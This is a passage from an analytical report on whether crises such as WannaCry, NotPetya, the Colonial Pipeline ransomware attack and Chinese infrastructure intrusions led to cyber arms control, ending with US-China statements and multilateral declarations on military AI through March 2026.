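- International humanitarian law, the rules on how to fight a war, including the duty to spare civilians.

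*Back to Square One?*, a paper from CCDCOE, the NATO research centre in Tallinn, reports that Cuba, Russia and China objected to the text. Only Cuba published its reasons, arguing that the text would treat malicious use of computers as equivalent to armed attack and legitimise war in cyberspace. Andrei Krutskikh, Russia's chief negotiator, said that rights of self-defence and countermeasures should not come before reliable means of attribution.

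Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) dismisses these objections. Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, who wrote it, had run the *Tallinn Manual* project, so they had a stake in the legal view that the objectors rejected. They point out that very few cyber operations would amount to an armed attack, and that applying the rules on conduct in war doesn't mean approving of the war. They answer Krutskikh's point by saying that a state may act in self-defense only if a reasonable state would do so on the same evidence, and that a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country breaks the law even if its mistake was reasonable.

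The legal argument is convincing, but the objection made more political sense than Schmitt and Vihul allow. A rule that lets victims strike back is worth most to states that can trace attacks and retaliate, and the United States could do both better than Cuba. Schmitt and Vihul themselves suggest that the objectors may have wanted to deny the West a legal justification for responding to the objectors' own attacks. The American negotiator, Michele Markoff (2017), went further in her closing statement, *Explanation of Position*, saying that those who would not affirm these rules seemed to believe that their states could act in cyberspace without any limits.

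Western states had already argued over Article 51 in the previous groups, before the attacks. In 2015 the experts avoided the dispute by "recalling that the Charter applies in its entirety", which each side could interpret in its own way. The Cipher Brief judged that by the end of that year's session the group already faced difficulties it might not be able to overcome.

WannaCry came when the negotiation was nearly over, but that does not fully explain the failure. The chairman kept the talks open and circulated a revised text in July, after NotPetya, and that failed too. The states also lost their work outside the disputed legal paragraph. Markoff said the group had made progress on how to carry out the norms and on confidence-building measures, and that this work had been in vain. Lawfare reported that the experts had come close to declaring attacks on critical parts of the internet's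 address system unacceptable. If the two outbreaks had made governments much keener to agree, they could have dropped the disputed paragraph and kept the rest.

Instead they split the forum in December 2018, when the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on the same subject. Russia's resolution created an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) in which every member state could take part. The American resolution created another GGE of 25 states, which started work from the reports of 2010, 2013 and 2015 (United Nations, 2021). Most countries voted for both. The Russian resolution reworded the 2015 norms and moved a statement that accusations against states "should be substantiated" from the section on law into the list of norms. The Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the United Nations (2019) later called the working group "our OEWG".

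### Accusations and sanctions

Outside the UN, governments relied on blaming and punishing attackers. American and British intelligence had linked WannaCry to North Korea by June 2017, according to press reports, but the White House did not formally accuse the country until December. Bossert admitted then that the United States had few ways left to put more pressure on a country it had already sanctioned so heavily. In September 2018 the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, and the Treasury sanctioned him and the company he worked for.

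Nearly eight months after NotPetya, Britain, the United States, Denmark and several other countries blamed the Russian military for the attack. On 15 March 2018 the US Treasury announced sanctions on Russian intelligence agencies and individuals, citing NotPetya and interference in the 2016 election. In July 2020 the European Union imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks, which covered people and organisations it linked to WannaCry and NotPetya.

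These accusations were new in that a group of allies made them together and could point to norms that Russia had agreed to. But the allies did not offer Russia a deal. When the United States threatened Chinese companies in 2015, it was willing to drop the threat in exchange for a specific promise. Russia had no comparable way to get the 2018 sanctions lifted, because they punished several kinds of conduct at once and Russia denied all of them.

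On 9 July 2017, less than two weeks after NotPetya, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Putin had discussed forming a joint cybersecurity unit to guard against election hacking, among other things. Members of his own party ridiculed the idea, and by that evening he had said it could not happen. Russia's interference in the 2016 election had made even a modest arrangement with Moscow hard to defend in Washington.

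### What the United States did about its own flaws

The US government used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying and attack. It had run the process largely in secret for years before WannaCry made it a public issue. Five days after the outbreak, two senators introduced a bill to put the process into law. Congress never passed the bill, but the White House published the VEP's charter on 15 November 2017.

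The release is probably the clearest policy result of the outbreaks. The Washington Times (2017) linked it to the loss of classified hacking tools that attackers had since reused, and Inside Privacy wrote that criticism over such attacks had motivated it. Dark Reading described it as a response to calls for change after the NSA leak. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, partly confirmed the link in *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, published by the White House. He wrote that recent incidents of global impact had increased the government's interest in a process that could withstand scrutiny. But he also wrote that he had been working on openness since he took the job, so the outbreaks may have hastened the release rather than caused it.

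The charter names the participating agencies, which include the departments of State and Commerce as well as intelligence agencies. They weigh the danger a flaw poses to users against its value for intelligence and police work, and also consider the interests of companies and relations with allies. They must regularly review any decision to keep a flaw secret. The charter exempts some flaws, for instance when an agreement with a foreign partner restricts disclosure.

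Joyce defended keeping some flaws secret. He argued that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because criminals and hostile states would keep looking for others. He added that the flaws the United States disclosed were unlikely to be the ones its rivals were using. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quoted him as saying that the government had given up "some really exquisite capabilities" for the sake of security and kept others secret.

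Estimates differ on how often two parties find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 zero-day flaws and estimated that outsiders find and publish only about 6 per cent of a stock of such flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied a larger set of flaws in browsers and phones that same year and estimated that a second party finds the same flaw in 15 to 20 per cent of cases. If the lower figure is right, keeping a flaw secret for a year exposes the public to relatively little risk. But neither estimate covers theft, which is how others obtained EternalBlue.

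Joyce's phrase also shows that the White House considered disarmament by one side unacceptable. He did not propose disarmament by both. The charter limits American practice only as far as American officials choose, and outsiders have had little chance to check it. The first public figures, released about seven years later, showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it had kept secret. Daniel (September 2026) argued in *After the Flood* that the large number of flaws found by AI now requires changes to the process.

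### Proposals from companies

On 14 February 2017, before either outbreak, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a treaty called the Digital Geneva Convention. Governments would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, to report flaws to software makers rather than stockpile them, and to limit the cyber weapons they developed. An independent body, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was responsible.

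Smith's proposal was therefore already developed when WannaCry struck, as Kingdon's account of policy windows requires. Two days after the outbreak, he compared the loss of the NSA's tool to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military and repeated his call for a convention. No major power took it up. The states with the best cyber weapons would have had to give up the most, and the proposal came from a company whose own product contained the flaw that WannaCry exploited. Many Western governments also feared that negotiating a new treaty would reopen the question of whether existing law applied and give Russia and China a chance to add controls on information.

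Some companies and governments made smaller promises. In April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft, Facebook and Cisco, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord and pledged not to help governments attack innocent citizens and enterprises. Google, Apple and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Russian or Chinese company. That November, President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a non-binding statement against attacks on infrastructure, elections and the core of the internet, among other things. About 50 states and several hundred companies and other organisations supported it at the start, but the United States, Russia and China, the governments whose restraint mattered most, did not. The United States joined in 2021.

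### Why shared harm was not enough

Chernobyl led to a convention within five months. Everyone knew where the radiation had come from, and the Soviet Union could accept a duty to report accidents without admitting to an attack. WannaCry also crossed borders without regard to alliances, but the suspected attackers in 2017 were states whose consent a general treaty would need. Russia could hardly bargain over NotPetya while denying any part in it. The public accusations also came seven or eight months after the attacks, so victims had already repaired most of the damage by the time anyone could have demanded a promise from the culprit.

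States also learned two conflicting lessons from the leak: that a secret weapon could escape and hurt its owner's allies, and how valuable a single good flaw could be. An agreement to give up such flaws would have required each side to prove that it had none left, which is especially hard because of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

Patching mattered as well. The earlier worked example assumed that only an agreement could prevent the harm. Now let s be the share of the harm that a state can prevent by itself. It signs only if

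(1 − s) × p × L > R + M.

In the earlier invented example, an agreement after a shock was worth 10 and cost 7, so the state signed. If patches and better firewalls would prevent half of the harm, the agreement is worth only 5 and the state refuses. WannaCry fits this case well, because its victims could have stopped it with a patch released two months earlier. For NotPetya, the share of harm that defenses could prevent, s, was lower because the malware could use stolen passwords to spread to patched machines. Companies could still limit the damage by separating their networks and keeping backups offline.

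## Ransomware, infiltrated infrastructure and the talks that followed, 2020–2025

After 2020 the United States suffered a new series of intrusions. Some intruders were spying, some were extorting money, and some seemed to be preparing for sabotage in a future war. The US response depended largely on which of these they were doing, and only an attack by criminals led to sustained talks with a rival government.

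### Spying through common software

In December 2020 FireEye found that hackers had entered its network through Orion, a SolarWinds program that many organisations use to manage their computers. The hackers had hidden code in a routine update, which about 18,000 customers installed. They spied on a much smaller number of these customers, including nine US government agencies and about 100 companies.

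On 15 April 2021 the United States formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, for the SolarWinds hack. It expelled ten people from the Russian diplomatic mission in Washington and sanctioned six Russian technology companies. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) reported that the SVR could have spied on or disrupted more than 16,000 systems. The same package also punished Russia for election interference and the occupation of Crimea, so, like the 2018 sanctions, it gave Moscow no single step that would get it lifted. Russia denied responsibility and expelled ten Americans.

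In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed a second campaign, in which hackers were using zero-day flaws in Exchange, its email server software. On 19 July the United States, the European Union, Britain and NATO issued coordinated statements about Chinese hacking. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) said that hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security had broken into tens of thousands of computers before Microsoft released a patch. NATO's statement was its first public condemnation of China for hacking, according to PBS's *Microsoft Exchange hack caused by China, U.S. and allies say*. Titterton and Tandon (2021) reported that China denied the accusation and denounced America's allies for joining in.

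The allies did not impose sanctions on China. The Nation Thailand's *U.S., allies accuse China of hacking Microsoft and condoning other cyberattacks* attributed this to their deep business ties with China. The Justice Department charged four Chinese hackers on the same day, but for an older campaign against governments and companies in at least a dozen countries.

Neither the SolarWinds nor the Exchange discovery led to talks on limits. The United States also spies through software, and a promise to stop would have bound its own agencies. The UN norms of 2015 don't forbid espionage. American officials could condemn the Exchange campaign as reckless because it left thousands of small organisations open to other attackers, but they had trouble saying which rule the SolarWinds hackers had broken.

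The Exchange affair did influence one US government decision about whether to disclose zero-day flaws or keep them. According to the White House, the National Security Agency found further flaws in Exchange and told Microsoft about them because they could have put so many networks at risk.

### The Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, whose line from Texas to New York carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the East Coast, found ransomware on its computers. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. It began to restart the line on 12 May and had the whole system running the next day, according to the Department of Energy's *Colonial Pipeline Cyber Incident*. Drivers queued for petrol during the shutdown, and the shortage led to emergency declarations in Washington, D.C. and 17 states (Axios, *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy*, 2023). The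 FBI identified the attackers as DarkSide, a criminal group based in Russia that rented its ransomware to others (Senate Republican Policy Committee, 2021).

Colonial paid a ransom of about 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million, on 8 May. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators a month later that paying had been the right decision because it helped end the shortages, Fortune (2021) reported. The day before he testified, the Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of the bitcoins, which were worth only $2.3 million because the price had fallen.

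In the United States, the attack prompted new regulation, much as the *Exxon Valdez* spill had. Within weeks the government required pipeline companies to report cyber incidents, and in March 2022 Congress passed a law extending a similar duty to critical infrastructure more broadly. Axios notes that experts still could not say why this attack had changed policy so much when earlier ones had not. Queues at petrol stations were probably part of the reason, since cyberattacks had seldom affected voters so directly.

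### Geneva and the arrests

Biden met Putin in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of 16 sectors, from energy to water, that he said should be off limits to attack by any means. He also asked Russia to act against ransomware gangs on its territory. The two presidents signed nothing on cyber conflict, but they agreed that experts from both countries would discuss what was off limits and follow up on particular cases.

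Biden tried to persuade Putin that ransomware threatened both their countries. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021), Biden said he had asked Putin how he would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields, and Putin had answered that it would matter. Biden also told Putin that the United States would respond with its own cyber operations if Russia broke these basic rules. When reporters asked whether he trusted Putin, Biden said, "this is about self-interest and verification of self-interest."

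Blame was less of an obstacle than it had been after NotPetya. Biden told the same reporters that he did not think the Russian government had planned the Colonial attack. Putin could therefore offer help without admitting anything or giving up any of his military's weapons.

Russia had already made its own proposals in September 2020, when Putin publicly suggested reviving the 2013 crisis channel, negotiating a cyber version of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and exchanging promises not to interfere in elections. He also called on all states to promise not to strike first with cyber weapons. PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) says Washington never seriously considered the election promise, because it wanted Russia to admit interfering in the 2016 election and saw no way to verify such a deal.

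According to PIR Center, informal consultations on ransomware began before the summit, amid alarm over the Colonial Pipeline attack. Anne Neuberger of the White House and Oleg Khramov of Russia's Security Council led the two teams. By September they had revived legal cooperation under a 1999 treaty, and the two national computer emergency teams were again exchanging warnings. The governments also exchanged lists of infrastructure they considered critical, but never negotiated what protection the listed infrastructure would receive. In October 2021 they jointly proposed a UN resolution on cyber security, after three years of sponsoring rival ones.

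On 14 January 2022 Russia announced the arrest of 14 people accused of working for REvil, another ransomware gang. REvil had attacked the meat company JBS in May 2021 and customers of the software supplier Kaseya less than three weeks after the summit. The Russian security service said it had acted on an American request. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an American official credited the expert talks for the arrests and said that one of those arrested had carried out the Colonial attack.

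Russia had about 100,000 troops on Ukraine's border at the time. Krebs on Security, a cybercrime blog, reported that many experts saw the arrests as an attempt to reduce the resulting tension. The American official denied any connection but declined to speak for the Kremlin's motives. The expert talks and the tension could both explain the arrests. The talks gave Russia names and evidence, but Russia made the arrests only seven months after the summit, when it had a particular use for American goodwill.

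Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Khramov said that after the arrests Moscow had sent the White House proposals for protecting both countries' infrastructure, and that Washington replied by withdrawing from the talks and closing the channel (TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*). He later said the break came in March.

Russia continued the REvil prosecutions without American help. In October 2024 a Russian court sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in prison, SecurityWeek reported. In June 2025 another four received five-year sentences but were released immediately because of time already served. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reports that these four were convicted of trading in stolen payment card data, and that the convictions were unrelated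 to REvil's best-known ransomware attacks. That December Khramov said cooperation could resume if Washington wanted it (Interfax, *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington*, 2025).

The Colonial attack probably helped trigger the expert talks. Russia had wanted a cyber dialogue for years, and the attack gave Washington a reason to accept one on ransomware, the subject it cared about. But the talks lasted less than a year and produced only exchanges of information and a few arrests.

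### Whether ransomware attacks fell

At Geneva, Biden said he would judge success by whether Russia acted against the criminals on its territory. In October 2021, an American official said Moscow had taken "some steps" but declined to describe them, Lyngaas reported for CNN. By December, senior officials had said publicly that they had seen no change in Russian behaviour, according to The Record.

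The best American figures come from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury to which banks report suspicious payments. It counted 458 ransomware incidents in the first half of 2021 and 793 in the second, a rise of 73 per cent (Hogan Lovells' *FinCEN analysis of BSA filings in 2021 reveals increased number and severity*). About three-quarters of the incidents in the second half involved ransomware linked to Russia (Nextgov's *Russia Linked to Nearly 75% of Late 2021 Ransomware Attacks, Per Analysis*, 2022).

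These numbers may understate the summit's effect. Reports are counted by the date a bank filed them, so some of the later ones must concern attacks from before Geneva. FinCEN also warned that better detection might explain part of the rise.

FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) counts incidents by the date of the attack instead.

| Year | Reported incidents | Change on the year before |
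|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,403 | |
| 2022 | 1,206 | −14% |
| 2023 | 1,512 | +25% |
| 2024 | 1,476 | −2% |

The fall in 2022 is the only sign in this series that the talks may have helped, and it is weak evidence. Cooperation ended in March of that year, and the war disrupted the gangs, some of which had both Russian and Ukrainian members. The United States had also been attacking the gangs directly. In October 2021 Reuters reported that American agencies and foreign partners had hacked REvil's servers and forced the group offline. The fall had reversed by 2023, when reported payments reached a record of about $1.1 billion.

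Payments then dropped to about $734 million in 2024. FinCEN links the drop to police operations against two large gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024. The United States and its allies carried out both operations without Russian help.

The 16 sectors that Biden had listed fared no better than others. Financial services and healthcare were both on the list, yet between 2022 and 2024 FinCEN counted 432 incidents in financial services and 389 in healthcare, more than in almost any other industry. In February 2024 ALPHV/BlackCat hit Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, and pharmacies across the country had trouble filling prescriptions. FinCEN's figures cover only what banks notice and report, so they may miss a modest effect, but they make a large or lasting one unlikely.

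### An agreement among the victims

In October 2021 the White House gathered about 30 countries for an online meeting on ransomware, the start of the Counter Ransomware Initiative. Members share information about attacks, help each other trace payments and train poorer countries' investigators. In 2023 most of them declared that their national governments should not pay ransoms. By its meeting in October 2024 the group had 68 members, including some international organisations. It met again in Singapore a year later.

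The Colonial attack and the other attacks that summer clearly hastened this initiative. But the initiative isn't arms control in the sense used here, because its members are mostly partners who already wanted the same thing. The United States did not invite Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the United States Should Have Invited Russia* calls that a mistake, partly because Russia's financial intelligence service had a good record of tracing dirty money and was building a tool to track cryptocurrency.

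The argument has some force, since the gangs were in Russia and the members could not arrest them there. But including Russia would have required members to share details of live investigations with a government that many of them suspected of protecting the gangs. Without Russia, the initiative also did not depend on Russian consent, so it survived the invasion of Ukraine and continued to grow.

### Footholds in American infrastructure

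In May 2023 Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand disclosed a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft called Volt Typhoon. It had broken into infrastructure in the United States and in Guam, an American island with bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had been inside some of them for at least five years.

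Volt Typhoon had stolen little of intelligence value. The agencies concluded from its choice of targets that it was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict. The hackers had not damaged anything, so this is an inference about their intentions, but it is a reasonable one. A water company's control systems contain few secrets, and access to them is mainly useful for disrupting the water supply.

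China rejected the American account. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published three reports claiming that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group and that American agencies had invented its connection to China, partly to win larger budgets. Several allied governments and private security companies had tracked the group's methods independently and supported the American account.

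A second group, Salt Typhoon, became publicly known in the autumn of 2024. American officials said it had broken into at least nine US telecommunications companies, collected records of who called whom, and gained access to the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps. It also tried to listen to the phones of Donald Trump and his running mate, J. D. Vance. China denied involvement. Although officials often mention the two groups together, the evidence on Salt Typhoon points to espionage. Its access might also be enough to disrupt phone networks, but the United States has not shown that this was the aim.

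On 10 April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a closed meeting between American and Chinese officials in Geneva the previous December. According to its sources, the Chinese officials linked the intrusions into American infrastructure to American support for Taiwan. Their remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but the Americans in the room took them as an admission and a warning. China's embassy in Washington accused the United States in response of using cybersecurity to smear China. If the report is right, China saw some benefit in the discovery of its hackers, because it showed Washington how a war over Taiwan could harm the United States.

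The two governments made no agreement on such footholds. The 2015 norm forbids a state to damage infrastructure intentionally, and a hacker who gains access and waits has not yet damaged anything. A new agreement would have to ban access itself. The United States would hesitate to accept that, since it had placed its own code in Russia's power grid, according to a 2019 *New York Times* report that Trump called untrue. China has made similar complaints about the United States. In October 2025 it accused the National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's national time, and said this could have disrupted communications and power.

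Such a promise would also be unusually hard to check. Volt Typhoon relied on stolen passwords and tools already on its victims' computers, so investigators had little foreign code to find. A company that finds no intruder can't be sure that an earlier one has left. China could also have kept the promise for years and broken it in the first week of a war, when it would have mattered most.

The advantage a state gives up, R in the earlier worked example, was small for Russia when it arrested a few criminals whom it could later release. China would have had to give up its ability to slow an American military response over Taiwan. To secure that, the United States would have needed a much stronger threat or something of comparable value to trade, and it offered neither. In January 2025 it sanctioned a Chinese company over Salt Typhoon, but in December the *Financial Times* reported that the Trump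 administration had halted plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security to protect a trade truce. The threat of sanctions had won a promise from China in 2015, but by 2025 Washington was less willing to make such a threat.

### Agreements on a diplomatic timetable

These shocks did not lead to limits, but the UN's cyber talks produced a series of agreements. The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) finished a consensus report on 12 March 2021, and the smaller GGE finished its own on 28 May. Russia, China and the United States accepted both.

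Both groups were working to deadlines set in 2018, and the OEWG was late only because of the pandemic, so the crises that preceded their reports do not explain the timing. Microsoft had disclosed the Exchange flaws ten days before the OEWG's report, and Colonial had shut its pipeline three weeks before the GGE's. Both reports mostly restate and explain the norms of 2015. The GGE did settle part of the dispute that had caused its predecessor to fail in 2017. It noted that international humanitarian law applies in armed conflict and, in response to Cuba's earlier objection, added that saying so does not legitimise or encourage conflict.

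A second OEWG began work in 2021. In 2023 its members agreed to set up a global directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024. Each participating government names a diplomat and a technical expert whom others can reach about a serious incident. More than 100 states had joined by 2025. The directory is a confidence-building measure much like the US–Russian links of 2013, but on a global scale. UN experts had been recommending something similar for about a decade.

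Governments also agreed on a binding treaty, though it does not limit what states do to one another. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to begin work on a cybercrime convention that Russia had proposed. The United States and the European Union voted against. Negotiators finished the text in August 2024, the Assembly adopted it that December without a vote, and more than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. Russia, China, the European Union and Britain signed, but the United States did not sign in Hanoi. The convention will come into force 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it.

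Parties to the convention must make hacking a crime and help each other collect electronic evidence of serious offences. Human rights groups and technology companies objected that repressive governments could use these provisions to pursue critics abroad. In principle, the convention also covers the problem Biden raised in Geneva. A state may refuse to extradite its own citizens, but it must then refer the case to its own prosecutors if another party asks. The trials of the REvil suspects suggest that this duty may achieve little where a government does not want to prosecute.

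In July 2025 the second OEWG agreed by consensus to replace itself with a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism. It is open to all states, decides by consensus and has two working groups, one on security threats and the rules for state behaviour and the other on helping countries improve their defences. The agreement called for an organising meeting by March 2026 and a review every five years. The Mechanism can discuss new binding rules but has no mandate to inspect anyone or decide who carried out an attack.

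The joint resolution of October 2021 is the only step at the UN that can be partly credited to a shock. *Mutual Warning*, a Tufts-hosted account of the short cyber détente, reports that Russia's chief negotiator considered the resolution a high point of the dialogue that resumed that year. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and Russia returned to rival resolutions. Yet both stayed in the OEWG, which reached consensus every year from 2022 to 2025 while Russia was at war and the bilateral channel was closed. Leaving would have let the other side write the rules, and the meetings did not require either country to hand over intelligence.

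So governments can agree on norms, contact points or even a treaty without a shock, provided that the treaty doesn't restrict their own cyber weapons. The Colonial attack sped up diplomacy by bringing senior officials together within weeks, whereas the UN took about a decade to turn a recommendation for contact points into a working directory. The talks that followed the attack depended on the goodwill of two presidents and ended when that goodwill ran out.

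The UN timetable has not produced a limit on cyber weapons either, and nothing in these years frightened both sides as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. The strong claim could therefore still hold for a much worse attack. But the discovery of Volt Typhoon should have been a favourable case for it, since Americans learned of a threat to their own water and power before anyone had disrupted either. Washington responded by searching its networks and accusing China, and Beijing had little reason to give up access that American alarm had shown to be valuable.

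## What was agreed on military AI before any AI crisis, 2019 to March 2026

By the end of March 2026, no AI system had caused a disaster or war scare that governments treated as a shock. The United States and China had nonetheless agreed on one principle for military AI, and dozens of other governments had signed declarations on the subject. These texts show what states would accept without a crisis, so a later agreement is good evidence that crises lead to arms control only if it goes further.

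### Woodside and Geneva

President Biden and President Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). They did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, although the *South China Morning Post* had reported a few days earlier that they would. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the outcome modest and noted that the Chinese statement was vaguer, listing AI with subjects such as drug control.

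At the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, American officials wanted to discuss what advanced AI might do if its makers lost control of it. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed this concern as academic and quickly turned to American export controls. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), which also draws on people familiar with the talks, reports that the Chinese refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that, the day after the talks, Washington said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing complained of American "restrictions and pressure".

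American experts disagree about what went wrong at the 2024 US-China talks on AI in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between Washington's technical experts and Beijing's political and foreign policy officials. But the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists China's science and industry ministries among the participants, so the mismatch may have been only partial. Ryan Hass, a former White House official for China, blames poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

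China's complaint about chips was more relevant to the talks than the Americans may have realized, because the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. China was already under limits on its AI that it had never agreed to, and it could easily see more talk of restraint as an attempt to add to them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally treat any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The Biden administration did not hold a second round of talks.

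### The Lima statement

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that a Chinese government summary made the same point about nuclear weapons. The two governments did not sign a joint document.

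No recent scare explains the timing. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons, and he described the principle as a place to start. The meeting was Biden's last with Xi as president, which gave officials a deadline, although Sullivan had no assurance that Donald Trump would keep to anything agreed there.

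Both sides gave up very little by making the statement. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government's restraint depended on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep humans in control, and they negotiated only when and how to say so. In the earlier worked example's terms, the advantage given up (R) was close to zero, and so was the exposure from inspection (M), because there would be no inspections. A very small benefit was therefore enough to justify agreeing.

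It also matched existing practice. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop", and Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. China had not published an equivalent, but its leaders have kept tight central control of their nuclear weapons. They have also promised since 1964 never to use them first, and a state that plans to fire only after an attack has less need for a machine that can launch within minutes.

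Experts outside government had also done much of the preparatory work. The Brookings Institution, an American research institute, began an unofficial dialogue in October 2019 with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Such "Track II" dialogues bring together former officials and academics, whose ideas governments can adopt or disown. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports 14 rounds. By April 2024, before the official talks in Geneva, the two teams had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

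Brookings later credited this dialogue with laying the groundwork for Lima, though it has an interest in saying so. Beijing had also heard the idea through official channels. Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported in May that the United States was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The unofficial talks probably helped by letting Chinese experts examine the principle for years before their government had to answer. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready, and an ordinary summit was enough of an opening.

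### What the Lima statement leaves out

The two presidents did not define "human control" or "the decision". A leader's decision depends on warning data and the options staff present. If AI produces both, a president with ten minutes to respond may do little more than approve its recommendation.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* defends the Lima principle with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on watch during the false alarm of September 1983. His screens showed five incoming American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would be much larger, and he did not recommend retaliation. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. The case is a good argument for human judgement, but Petrov's job was to assess warnings, while others decided whether to use nuclear weapons. Under the Lima wording, a government could automate Petrov's job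 and still claim to be honouring its commitment.

Two months before Lima, at a summit in Seoul, about 60 governments endorsed a broader text that called for human control over every action critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision. China refused to sign it. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan how Beijing's position had changed, he declined to speak for the Chinese. Part of the explanation may be that the Lima wording was narrower. The difference could become more important because the Pentagon believes that China is preparing to be able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which would make its leaders more dependent on automated sensors.

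The two governments had not agreed on a vocabulary either. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had worked on a glossary, starting with six terms that included "autonomy" and "autonomous weapons systems", but they compared the definitions their governments already used and did not try to write common ones. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that an agreement carries little weight if the two countries define its terms differently. Kimmel gives the example of "secure and controllable" AI, which one government may take to mean protecting users and the other to mean protecting itself from foreign threats.

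No one verifies the promise. To check it, inspectors would have to see how a state detects an attack and sends its launch orders, and few things would be more dangerous for a nuclear power to show a rival. This is an extreme form of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Even then, engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

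The dialogue lapsed after Lima. Sullivan urged Trump's team to continue it but found them not particularly interested. Trump and Xi promised to cooperate on AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, according to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, but they set no limits.

### Declarations on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. At the first, in The Hague that February, the United States presented its own declaration. States that endorse the declaration promise, among other things, to test military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first draft included a clause on human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it from the final version in November 2023.

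All of these texts are political commitments, and none provides for inspection.

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | more than 50 | yes | yes |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | nearly 60 by late 2024 | yes | no |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | more than 60 | yes | no |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | no | no |

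Russia endorsed none of them.

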